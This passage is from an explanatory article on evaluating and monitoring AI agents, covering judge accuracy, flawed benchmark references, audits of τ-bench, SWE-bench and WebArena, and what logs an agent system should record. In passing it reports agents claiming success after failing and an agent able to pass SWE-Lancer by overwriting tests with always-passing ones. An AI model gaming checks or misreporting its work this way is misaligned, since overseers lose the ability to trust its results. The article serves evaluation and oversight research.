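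The process score and the verdict on the outcome can differ. An agent that finds the right product but hits a login wall before adding it to the cart gets full marks for process, although the user doesn't have the product. With GPT-5 as the agent on the WebTailBench benchmark, the verifier judged the process successful in 63.5% of runs and the outcome successful in only 39.9%. A single score would either penalize the agent for obstacles it couldn't control or count users as served when they weren't.

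An agent can also reach the right outcome through a faulty process. In many of Mohammadi's faulty runs, the agent refunded the right amount without checking eligibility. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) looks for process errors in more detail by having a judge determine which subgoal each step serves, whether that subgoal was feasible at the time, and whether the step made progress towards it. The original OSWorld benchmark scores only the final state.

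To test the Universal Verifier, Rosset and colleagues compared its outcome verdicts with human labels on 140 runs, alongside two earlier judges.

| Judge | Cohen's kappa | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge (GPT-4o) | 0.31 | 45% | 24% |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | 0.44 | 22% | 33% |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | 0.64 | 1% | 32% |

On another 106 runs, the verifier's kappa was 0.58, about the same as between two human annotators (0.53–0.57). It almost never accepts a failed run, but it rejects about a third of the successful ones, so a shop that used it to check refunds would have to review many that were handled correctly.

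These results don't isolate the effect of the rubric, because the verifier also uses a different model and selects screenshots differently. The researchers informally estimate that better rubrics accounted for about half of the improvement in kappa during development.

Even expert labels depend on what the experts count as success. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 AgentRewardBench runs that experts had labelled successful and considered 8 of them failures under their own guidelines. When human annotators saw the verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. They may have noticed errors they had missed, or deferred to the verifier.

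### Why reading alone misleads

An agent's closing message is often the easiest part of a run to read but also the least reliable, because agents often report success after failing. WebJudge therefore leaves the final answer out of its input.

Mohammadi's experiment shows how a judge that reads only the customer's request and the agent's reply can seem better than it is. The judge, a model with 14 billion parameters, also knew the desk's procedure. It was tested on four kinds of fault that didn't change the reply, and it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs of each kind. This looks like partial success until one checks how often it flagged the correct run from which each faulty run came:

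$$\Delta = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{faulty run}) - P(\text{flag} \mid \text{matching correct run})$$

For these faults $\Delta$ was zero. The judge was reacting to the type of case, and it flagged a third of all correct runs.

When the same model saw the full trace and was told to check each step, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. But it still tended to accept the reply's claims. Mohammadi had added an invented promise to some replies, using four different promises. The judge caught one of the four every time, but caught the other three in only one of 42 runs. So a judge can check every tool call correctly and still miss a false statement to the customer, unless its instructions also tell it to compare the reply with the trace.

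A judge can also mistake a long sequence of actions for diligence. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists a preference for longer runs among the biases of judges that compare two runs, along with a failure to notice wrong arguments or calls to tools that don't exist. Length is a poor guide to success because failed runs tended to be shorter than successful ones in the SWE-Gym runs used by *CatchBench*, but are typically longer in OSWorld.

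### Letting the judge query the environment

A judge can look for evidence itself instead of receiving a reference. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges that could do this with judges that read only the instruction and the record of the run. They used 155 tasks and 516 runs, covering web research, files and databases, and office software. The evidence-seeking judges could browse the web for the research tasks. For the other tasks, the researchers replayed the agent's recorded actions to rebuild the final state, which these judges could inspect with tools.

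The table shows F1 scores for two models as judges, first when they could only read and then when they could use tools. F1 combines precision with the share of successful runs that the judge identifies, and is given here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Tasks | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad web research | 60.8 → 65.9 | 63.7 → 72.5 |
| Deep web research | 68.4 → 75.7 | 62.9 → 82.1 |
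| Files | 60.4 → 67.5 | 60.3 → 72.6 |
| Databases | 65.5 → 67.3 | 66.3 → 72.7 |
| PowerPoint | 45.1 → 76.3 | 58.4 → 83.1 |
| Word | 48.4 → 72.2 | 69.8 → 78.6 |
| Excel | 64.4 → 81.9 | 70.1 → 79.7 |
| Overall | 59.0 → 72.4 | 64.5 → 77.3 |

Tools helped both GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 on every kind of task. Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge without tools, scored 75.1 overall, above GPT-5 mini with tools but below DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools.

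The absolute F1 scores are less impressive than they look, because a judge that accepted every run would score about 67 on the file and database tasks. About half of those runs were successful, so that judge would have 50% precision and 100% recall. GPT-5 mini scored roughly the same on these tasks, even with tools.

A judge that can access the final state still has to work out from the instruction what that state should be, decide what to inspect and interpret what it finds. DeepSeek-V3.2 did better when it could take more turns, with the largest gains from raising a low limit. More reasoning helped less consistently. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 with low reasoning effort, 76.0 with medium and 73.8 with high. *WebDevJudge*, which tests how well judges assess websites from static observations and through interaction, also found a significant gap between model judges and human experts and attributes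 it to basic limitations of the models.

### Do stronger judges need less help?

Many of the judges in these experiments are no longer among the strongest models, and newer judges may need references somewhat less because better models make fewer reasoning errors. On Mohammadi's full traces, an 8-billion-parameter model flagged all 100 correct runs, while the 14-billion-parameter model flagged none. Both had the information they needed, but only the larger model could use it. The results from Krumdick and colleagues also suggest that a judge needs references less when it can answer more of the questions itself.

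But a more capable judge can't supply a private fact that is missing from its input, such as a colleague's earlier refund, so the lower limit on errors still applies to it.

Kumar and colleagues compared three judges on 1,100 claims about documents. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. The judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them, so the weakest judge with the documents beat the strongest one without them. Three models are too few to establish a general limit on accuracy without the documents, and a future model might know more about the documents' subjects.

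Upgrading a judge's model can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. When Rosset and colleagues ran WebVoyager's judge on GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o, the share of failures it accepted fell from 45% to 10%, but the share of successes it rejected rose from 24% to 44%. The upgraded judge's kappa was 0.43, still well below the Universal Verifier's 0.64 with the same model.

Someone also has to check the judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. A team that uses the newest model as its agent and a similar model as its judge would therefore still need people to label many test cases.

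A capable judge can recognise that it lacks information. In an example from Shi and colleagues, an agent gave 9 August 2025 as the release date of a technical report. A judge without tools replied that it couldn't verify the date, while a judge with a browser found the correct date, 19 September. A verdict of "can't tell" is useful because someone can then look up the missing fact.

A judge's guess can do more harm than no verdict if a model acts on it. Kumar and colleagues had models revise their answers using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the instructions the answers had to follow. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. When the models were told to revise without feedback, the share rose to 87%.

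## What happens when the reference itself is wrong?

Human labels and expected databases can be wrong, although the comparisons of judges so far have mostly treated them as true. If the shop builds a test case for order 4417 from its outdated record, the gold label requires a refund of $120. An agent that looks up the actual payment and refunds $102 fails the test, and a monitor that approves this refund loses a point.

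Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare a new test for a disease with an established test that is sometimes wrong, which they call an imperfect reference standard. If the established test misses an infection that the new test detects, the new test's correct result counts as a false alarm.

When errors are rare, even a fairly accurate reference can make a good monitor look bad. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 50 are wrong and 950 are correct, and the reference correctly labels 95% of each group. The table shows the average result.

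| | Actually wrong | Actually correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled wrong | 47.5 | 47.5 | 95 |
| Labelled correct | 2.5 | 902.5 | 905 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Suppose 50 of an agent's 1,000 actions are wrong, and the reference labels 95% of the wrong actions and 95% of the correct ones accurately. On average, it labels 95 actions "wrong", made up of 47.5 of the 50 wrong actions and 47.5 of the 950 correct ones. A perfect monitor flags only the 50 wrong actions, so it catches 47.5 of the 95 labeled "wrong" and appears to miss half of the errors.

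The labels also suggest that 9.5% of the actions were wrong, nearly twice the true share. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let $Se$ be the share of wrong actions that the reference labels wrong, $Sp$ the share of correct actions that it labels correct, and $\pi$ the true share of wrong actions. The share labelled wrong is then

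$$p = \pi \, Se + (1-\pi)(1-Sp)$$

and solving for $\pi$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

$$\pi = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1} = \frac{0.095 + 0.95 - 1}{0.95 + 0.95 - 1} = 0.05$$

This recovers the true 5% only under some assumptions. Somebody has to know $Se$ and $Sp$, which usually means checking a sample of the labels against a better reference. The same rates have to hold for the actions in question, so rates measured on simple refunds may not apply to orders with several items. The reference also has to be better than chance, meaning $Se + Sp > 1$.

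A small mistake in $Sp$ changes the estimate a lot when errors are rare. If the shop believed $Sp$ was 0.93, it would estimate that 2.8% of the actions were wrong, and with 0.97 it would estimate 7.1%. The correction also gives only the overall rate, so it can't show which of the 95 labels are false.

### When the monitor and the reference make the same mistakes

The table compares three monitors on the same 1,000 actions. The second and third are both right 95% of the time, as is the reference. The second monitor's mistakes are independent of the reference's, while the third makes exactly the same mistakes as the reference.

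| Monitor | Errors caught: actual / apparent | Correct actions flagged: actual / apparent |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% / 50% | 0% / 0.3% |
| 95% accurate, independent mistakes | 95% / 50% | 5% / 5.2% |
| 95% accurate, same mistakes as the reference | 95% / 100% | 5% / 0% |

The third monitor looks flawless and scores higher than the perfect one, although half of its alarms are false. This can happen if the shop has one language model label the test cases and uses a similar model as the monitor. Both models might, for example, take an agent's confident closing message as proof that it issued the refund.

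If the monitor's mistakes are independent of the reference's, a calculation similar to Rogan and Gladen's recovers the monitor's true performance. For the third monitor, it would give about 100 caught out of 50 wrong actions, which is impossible, so the mistakes are not independent. But if the monitor and the reference shared only some of their mistakes, the result could be plausible and still too high.

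### Wrong answers in agent benchmarks

Audits have found many errors in the references that agent benchmarks use. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. The checklist covers whether a task can be solved only by an agent with the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure, whether a passing result means success, and whether the benchmark's developers report its flaws. Seven benchmarks had problems with the tasks, seven had problems with the checks, and all ten fell short on reporting.

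Their best-known example is an agent that does nothing. τ-bench includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and a run passes if the database stays the same. An agent that returned empty responses would therefore pass 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o passed only 35% of the airline tasks. The expected database is correct in these cases, but it is a poor reference for judging whether the customer received a proper answer.

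References can also become wrong over time. In the Chrome section of the OSWorld benchmark, changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks, which lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points. An agent may also be able to change the reference itself. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming tasks, an agent could score 100% without doing the work by overwriting the tests with ones that always pass.

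Some of τ-bench's expected actions were wrong from the start. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed every airline and retail task. One expected solution exchanged an item for the identical item, which the shop's policy forbids. Another gave a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking. The instructions were underspecified in 31 of 50 airline tasks and 53 of 115 retail tasks, even though Yao and colleagues had tried to remove ambiguities by hand. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that the flaws limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks.

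They corrected the expected actions, added detail to the instructions and, for some tasks, listed several acceptable solutions. The table shows success rates, averaged over three runs, before and after these changes.

| Model | Airline: original / corrected | Retail: original / corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% / 78.9% | 77.1% / 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% / 72.1% | 73.3% / 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% / 58.5% | 64.3% / 66.9% |

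GPT-5 goes from last to first on the airline tasks. Clearer instructions also make the tasks easier, so the old answers probably don't explain the whole increase.

Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues developed τ-bench, later released τ³-bench, which includes many corrections from outside the company. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking hosted at Princeton University, dropped tasks with known issues instead of repairing them. Its page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)* lists such issues in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaves those tasks out. Dropping tasks takes less work, but each of the remaining 26 is worth almost four percentage points.

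The checks in WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, pass some failed runs and reject some successful ones. Zhu and colleagues found that the checks overestimated performance by 1.4–5.2%, partly because they accepted answers padded with irrelevant information. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, looked for successes that the checks had rejected. They ran GPT-5.5 in four settings on a subset of 165 tasks and reviewed the failed runs by hand. In 47 of these runs the agent had succeeded, for example by giving the right answer in an unexpected format. These runs made up 15.5% to 24.6% of the true successes, depending on the setting.

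The rejected successes also distorted a comparison. In one pair of settings, raising the limit from 15 to 25 steps appeared to reduce the number of solved tasks from 49 to 43. After the review, the numbers were 58 and 57. But Gan and colleagues reviewed only runs marked as failures, so their corrections could only raise a score. Any failed runs that the checks had accepted still count as successes in the corrected totals.

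Other researchers have corrected WebArena itself. *Surfer 2* (2025) fixed 71 tasks with wrong labels, including one where the expected number of orders was 24 instead of 21. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes a revised release, WebArena-Verified, with audited tasks and answers, deterministic checks and version-controlled data.

Correcting the answers can change which agent looks best. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) tested 16 agents that translate questions into database queries, using a set of tasks before and after correction. The agents' ranks changed by five places on average, and one agent rose from 14th to 5th.

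### OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified shows that expert review doesn't guarantee a good reference. Its tasks come from real software issues, and an agent's code has to pass tests that the agent can't see. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and keeping 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a second audit, in which at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

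They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task description didn't mention. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a code change that fixed three.
- In 5.1%, there were other problems.

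OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model found hard, so the 59.4% does not apply to all 500 tasks. It amounts to about 82 flawed tasks, or at least 16% of the benchmark.

Flawed tests can also reward agents for remembering the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark instead of repairing it, and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

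OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, and a separate review with five engineers per task found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and no longer recommends it. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so more of the benchmark may be broken.

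### Errors in the grading software

A correct reference solution can still produce a wrong gold label if the grading software has a bug. Chen found that τ-bench runs the reference solution to get the expected database, then leaves the database in that state. τ-bench's own software isn't affected, because it uses the verdict calculated before that. But Chen's software graded each run afterwards, so it compared the reference solution with itself. It recorded a success rate of 94.3% over 4,320 runs. When Chen replayed the agents' actions on a clean database, the rate was 65.5%, and a different agent came first.

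A missing grade can be just as misleading. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) examined why HAL's general-purpose agent scored 13 percentage points below an agent built for τ-bench. The benchmark grades a run only after the conversation formally ends, and the general-purpose agent often stopped without formally ending it. Only 51% of its runs were graded, and HAL stored the rest as failures. Grading those runs raised the agent's success rate from 30% to 43% on the tasks Liu compared, and the gap disappeared.

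Most of this gain came from tasks where the database was supposed to stay the same, which an agent can pass by doing nothing. But 23 of the ungraded runs made a required change to the database and were real successes.

### Code that passes its tests but is insecure

A test can also be right about everything it checks and still be a poor reference because it checks too little. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, studied this in agents that write or repair security-sensitive code. They gave 150 tasks to seven agent systems, all using GPT-4o mini, and got 1,030 valid runs.

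They first checked that the code was valid and passed the available functional tests. They then checked its security with a scanner and a score for how easily an attacker could exploit it. In 252 runs, the code passed the functional tests but raised a security concern. A manual review confirmed 170 of these as silent failures, including 39 where the agent had added a relevant but incomplete defence. The other 82 were false alarms.

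| Type of silent failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent left out a necessary protection | 82 |
| The agent introduced a new vulnerability | 52 |
| The agent added a protection that an attacker could get around | 36 |

In one case, the agent had to repair code that built a system command from a user's input. It added a limit on the input's length and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous command in place. The tests used only harmless inputs, so the code passed.

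The 170 failures make up 16.5% of the runs, but this isn't an estimate of how often agents write insecure code. Bai and colleagues chose tasks to find many types of failure, and GPT-4o mini is an old and fairly weak model. They also reviewed only the runs the security checks had flagged, so they could not count vulnerabilities the checks missed.

The manual labels are uncertain too. One author reviewed all 252 cases, and another independently labelled a sample of 35. In 5 of the 35, they disagreed about whether there was a silent failure. Cohen's kappa for the verdicts, which also distinguished full from partial failures, was 0.63.

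### Using several references

One remedy is to label each action with several references and take the majority verdict. If three references are each right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 \approx 0.007$$

In the example with 1,000 actions, a perfect monitor would then appear to catch about 88% of the errors instead of 50%. This requires three times as many labels, and it doesn't help if the references all contain the same mistakes.

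Independent references are hard to get. In the study by Bai and colleagues, at least three of the seven systems left the same type of vulnerability in 26 tasks. Those tasks accounted for 107 of the 170 failures. The systems worked in different ways, but they shared a model, the same tasks and similar prompts. Three judges built on one model could make the same mistakes for similar reasons. References that use different evidence, such as a payment record, a test and a human reviewer, seem more likely to be independent.

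*OmniStepBench* (2026) uses a version of this idea that requires less review. Simple rules pick out suspicious scores, such as points for an empty output, and a judge from a different model family reviews only those. Scores that the evidence doesn't support become zero. The review can only lower scores, so it won't help an agent whose success the first judge missed.

### Asking experts to settle disagreements

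Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts review 496 runs from four tool-use benchmarks. The experts disagreed with the benchmark's verdict in 92 cases, or 18.5%. The review took 89 hours of annotators' time, about 11 minutes per task.

At that rate, reviewing all 1,000 actions in the example would take about 180 hours. The shop could save most of this time by reviewing only the actions where the monitor and the reference disagree. With a perfect monitor, there would be about 50 such actions, so the review would take nine hours and correct every false label. But with the monitor that copies the reference's mistakes, there would be no disagreements, and all 50 false labels would remain. The shop should therefore also review a random sample of the actions where the monitor and the reference agree.

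Experts are an imperfect reference too, as the history of SWE-bench Verified shows. It helps if they see the evidence before anyone else's verdict. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers judged each task themselves before they looked at the automated analysis.

Testing the grading software before paying experts is also worthwhile. Chen ran grading software on cases with known answers, such as a run that accomplishes nothing, which should fail, and the reference solution, which should pass. These tests, together with checks that grading leaves the database unchanged, detected 54 of the 57 faults Chen had planted.

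### Allowing "cannot tell"

Some cases don't have enough evidence for any verdict, and forcing one creates false labels. *AgentEval* (2026) describes a system for assessing agents that keeps "unknown" as a separate verdict and records the reasons for it. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) distinguishes between having no standard to judge by and having a standard but too little evidence. These problems need different remedies. Somebody has to write a policy on partial refunds if the shop has none, or find the payment record if it is missing.

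Unknown cases turn a score into a range. Chen describes an audit method that reports the success rate as

$$\left[\frac{P}{N},\ \frac{P+U}{N}\right]$$

where $P$ is the number of runs that the evidence shows to have passed, $U$ is the number of unknowns and $N$ is the total. If HAL had treated its ungraded runs as unknown, the general-purpose agent's score would have been a range from 30% to roughly 80%. This includes the 43% that Liu found, but it is too wide to show which of the two agents was better. A monitor that often answers "cannot tell" also leaves more work for people, so its developers should report how often it does so.

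### Publishing how each label was made

A score doesn't show which answers, software and reviewers produced it. Liu recommends that leaderboards publish the share of runs they graded and the version of the grading software. When the software changes, they should also publish which verdicts changed. One release of τ²-bench revised the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. When Liu regraded 800 old runs, 77 verdicts changed, and two models swapped places. The release notes listed the task fixes but included no warning that old and new scores weren't comparable.

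Original and corrected labels should both be available, as in the WebArena audit by Gan and colleagues, so that readers can see how much the conclusions depend on the corrections. Repeated runs are useful for the same reason. When Vaghasiya and colleagues ran one benchmark 23 times with the same setup and a language-model judge, scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%.

Publication makes errors easier to find. Liu's audit used only public files. HAL's maintainers confirmed the problems and added warnings within five weeks, although they left the archived scores unchanged. But published answers can also end up in a model's training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce some SWE-bench Verified solutions from memory. A benchmark's developers can keep the answers private and publish only how they made and checked them, but then outsiders can't check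 individual labels.

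## What must a monitoring system record, and when?

A manager who reviews a refund three weeks later can use only what the monitoring system stored and whatever still exists elsewhere. The shop therefore has to decide in advance which judgements it will want to make, and store the information those judgements require.

The limit on judging from a trace also works as a design rule. Let $s$ be a complete situation, including the things nobody recorded. Let $R(s)$ be the record the system keeps, and $c(s)$ the verdict a fully informed judge would give. The record is sufficient if, for all situations $s$ and $s'$,

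$$R(s) = R(s') \ \Rightarrow\ c(s) = c(s')$$

Situations that leave the same record must deserve the same verdict. To apply this rule, the shop can take two situations that deserve different verdicts and record what differs between them. A correct refund and a duplicate differ in how much the customer had already got back, so the record needs the total refunded before the call. The shop can't think of every such pair, but past complaints are a good place to start.

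The table applies the rule to the four kinds of reference information. It also has a row for the action, because a judge compares the action with the reference information.

| | What to store | When to capture it | Who should write it | Verdict it permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | The tool, its arguments, the return code, and where each argument came from | At the call | The software that runs the tools | Whether the call executed |
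| Instructions | Messages with their senders, and the version of the policy in force | On arrival, before the action | The chat server and the policy archive | Whether the agent did what it was told and nothing more |
| State | The affected rows before and after | In the same transaction as the change, and again later if effects are delayed | The database | Whether the preconditions held, what changed, and whether "done" was true |
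| Established facts | Each value with its source and time | When the agent reads it, and again when someone checks it | The source, such as the payment provider | Whether the action fitted the evidence and the facts |
| User's understanding | The exact text on the screen, the reply and any later objection | When the screen appears, before the action | The website or app | Whether the user's "yes" covered the action |

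The verdict in the last row is the least certain. The shop can store what the customer saw, but this is only evidence of what the customer understood.

### A record for order 4417

Suppose several things go wrong with order 4417 at once. The customer paid $102 for a lamp, a kettle and a toaster, but the order record still shows the price before the discount, $120. That morning a colleague refunded $34 for the lamp and forgot to cancel it. The customer now writes to the agent to get the lamp cancelled. A record that follows the table would look like this:

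| Time | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:05 | Customer's message: "please cancel 4417" | Chat server |
| 14:02:05 | Refund policy in force: version 31 | Policy archive |
| 14:02:19 | Order lookup: lamp, kettle, toaster; price $120, last updated six days ago | Tool software |
| 14:02:30 | Screen: "Cancel 4417?" Reply: "Yes" | Website |
| 14:02:41 | `cancel_order`, 4417: status changes from "active" to "cancelled" | Database |
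| 14:02:44 | Refund of $120, amount taken from the 14:02:19 lookup: refunded total changes from $34 to $154 | Database |
| 14:02:50 | Screen: "Done" | Website |
| 23:00:00 | Ledger: $102 paid, $34 refunded at 09:15, $120 refunded at 14:02 | Payment provider |

The agent cancelled the order that the customer named, so it followed the instruction literally. But $34 had already been refunded before the agent issued its refund. The ledger shows that the $120 was also wrong on the facts. Whether it was wrong on the evidence the agent had depends on how long the shop lets an agent rely on a stored price. Six days is probably too long if the agent could have asked the payment provider.

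The question on the screen didn't list the items, so the "yes" is poor evidence that the customer wanted to cancel the kettle and the toaster, and the manager has to ask the customer. If the customer wanted to cancel everything, the agent should have refunded the remaining $68, so it overpaid by $52. If the customer wanted to cancel only the lamp, the agent should have refunded nothing, and the shop has to restore the other two items as well as recover the $120.

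### What cannot be rebuilt later

The shop could collect some of these entries after a complaint. The payment provider will still have its ledger, and an archive of policy versions will show which one applied. The state before the action is more likely to be lost, because most databases keep only the current value of each field unless someone has turned on change history.

*Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey on running agent systems, describes existing logs and traces as often unreliable or incomplete and recommends adding checkpoints, which are saved copies of the state. Coding agents are easier to monitor in this respect because the revisions in a code repository can serve as checkpoints.

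It is also hard to reconstruct what the user saw. A developer who opens the confirmation page a month later sees the current version, which may have been changed to list the items. If a language model wrote the question, running the model again may produce different words. *Soei* (2026), which proposes a way to make coding agents' work observable, requires that the same evidence produce the same view at any later time. A record that only links to the live order page fails this requirement, because the page changes with the order.

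An agent's memory can also change before a failure appears. According to *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026), an outdated memory read at step 3 can lead to a failure at step 18. By then the agent may have replaced the memory with a newer one, so the system should store the memory's value and age when the agent reads it.

Even a copy made just before the agent's action can be out of date, because a colleague may issue a refund between the copy and the action. The database can avoid this by saving the old and new values in the same transaction as the agent's action.

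A monitor meant to stop the refund needs most of this information earlier than a manager does. Partnership on AI's September 2025 report, *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that tracks an agent as it works, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or alerts a person. It recommends checks before an action, during it and across several steps, because no single check catches everything. The ledger entry at 23:00 can help repair the damage, but the monitor would have to query the ledger before 14:02:44 to prevent it.

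The report also names three factors that determine how much detection an agent needs:

- **Stakes**, which are high if, for example, the agent handles sensitive data or can create legal liability.
- **Reversibility**, which is low for financial transactions, deleted data and sent messages.
- **Affordances**, meaning what the agent's design lets it do, such as choosing its own tools or keeping a memory between sessions.

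The same factors are a reasonable guide to how much to record. Refunds are financial transactions, so the shop should store every row of the table before the agent issues a refund. For a lookup that changes nothing, storing the call and its result is usually enough.

### Recording permission and outcome separately

The log entry "refund issued" doesn't show whether anyone authorised the refund. TinyFish's *Records nobody reads until something breaks* points out that nobody can reconstruct an authorisation from a log that never required one. It describes an Internet-Draft, a proposal for an internet standard, under which the system keeps two records of each high-risk action that changes state. It records the authorisation before the action and the outcome afterwards, with enough shared details to show if either record is missing.

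If a refund has an authorisation record but no outcome record, it failed, is still in progress, or succeeded without being recorded. Somebody should then check with the payment provider before the agent tries again. If there is an outcome record but no authorisation record, either the agent acted without permission or the authorisation record was lost. If the system wrote only a single record at the end, a crash halfway through would leave no sign that the agent had attempted the refund.

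A shop can also have the customer sign the authorisation digitally. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed "mandates" in which a user states what an agent may buy or approves a particular cart. Neither the shop nor the customer can then change the text without the change being detectable. But a signature doesn't make the text any clearer, so a signed "Cancel 4417?" would still leave the manager with the same doubt about the kettle.

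### What the OpenTelemetry conventions cover

Many developers record agents with OpenTelemetry, an open framework for collecting data about running software. It represents a run as a set of spans, each recording a single operation with a start time, an end time and various fields. Its conventions give the fields standard names so different tools can read them.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets a requirement level for each field that developers may fill in when a program calls a model. The table combines these levels with the wider list of fields in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*.

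| Information | Status in the conventions |
|---|---|
| Type of operation, provider of the model | Required |
| Error type, conversation ID, name of the requested model | Required under certain conditions |
| Number of tokens, most model settings | Recommended |
| Messages to and from the model, system instructions, tool definitions | Optional |
| Arguments and results of tool calls, retrieved documents | Fields exist |
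| State before the action, user's approval, what the user's screen showed | No field of their own |

A developer who fills in only the required and recommended fields will know how many tokens the customer's message contained but not its text. The text is optional mainly for privacy reasons. The documentation warns that messages are likely to contain personal data, and it lets developers shorten or filter them. Tool definitions are optional because they can be long, but a judge needs them to check an agent's claim that it can't access something.

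Some of the existing fields also leave out details a judge would want. The record of a retrieved document needs only an identifier and a relevance score, so if someone edits the document later, the trace won't show which version the agent read. There are fields for an evaluator's score, label and explanation, but none for the reference information the evaluator used. An auditor could see that a judge had marked a refund "correct" but not whether the judge had compared it with $120 or $102.

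TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* argues that the fields for an agent's name and version help a developer find the build that failed, but an auditor can't use them to find out who authorised the agent to act, or within what limits.

A company can add its own fields for the missing information, but another company's monitor won't be able to interpret them. The standard fields may change too. OpenTelemetry has moved its conventions for generative AI to a separate repository, which had no official release as of 21 August 2026, according to TrueFoundry's *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions*.

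The software that developers use to build agents is another weak point, because a standard name for a field is of little use if the software never fills the field in. *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, published in 2026 by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, finds that today's agent frameworks do not consistently produce the records that businesses need to monitor agents.

### Knowing that a run failed and knowing why

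A record that is sufficient for one verdict can be insufficient for another. Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, tested whether the records that reveal a failure also reveal which step caused it. They generated runs in which a group of software components had to update one particular ticket, document or order. A faulty run goes like this:

1. The task calls for a change to record A. A registry links short references to records, and has valid entries for both A and another record, B.
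2. One component picks the reference for B. The reference is valid, so no error appears.
3. Several steps later, another component looks up the reference and gets B.
4. A tool changes B and reports success.
5. A final check compares the record that should have changed with the one that did, and marks the run as failed.

The benchmark has 96 correct traces and 216 faulty ones. The faulty traces form 108 pairs. The two traces in a pair have the same task, wrong reference and final failure, but a different component picked the wrong reference in each. Each of the nine components causes 24 of the failures.

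Zhu and Pu gave five language models the same runs with different amounts of detail. The table shows the range across models, as percentages. F1 measures how well a model tells failed runs from correct ones. The last column shows the share of failed runs for which the model named the step that caused the failure.

| What the model saw | F1 for detecting failure | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 99.3–100 | 33.8–97.2 |
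| Metadata, including tool names and arguments | 99.5–100 | At most 0.5 |
| Fields compatible with OpenTelemetry or OpenInference | 99.5–100 | At most 0.5 |
| Trace with its content blacked out | 78.9–100 | At most 0.5 |
| Only the order, type, status and links of events | 82.7–100 | 0 |

OpenInference is a set of conventions that extends OpenTelemetry for AI applications. Given the metadata or either set of compatible fields, the models attributed about 98–99% of the failed runs to the incorrect update, where the damage became visible, rather than to the mistake several steps earlier.

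The high detection scores are weak evidence of how well a model could detect an error in the shop. Step 5 had already compared the result with the expected state, and the trace contained the outcome, so the models mainly had to notice that a check had failed. The shop would have to build a similar check for refunds itself.

The experiment shows only that a sparse OpenTelemetry record is inadequate for finding the cause. Zhu and Pu kept just the fields that had a direct general equivalent in the conventions, and used the same set for OpenInference. A developer who switches on the optional messages would record more.

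### Which fields reveal the cause?

Zhu and Pu then sorted the fields into seven groups and removed one group at a time, using 144 of the failed runs. The table shows how often the models still named the correct step.

| Group removed | What it contains | Correct step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 40.3–100 |
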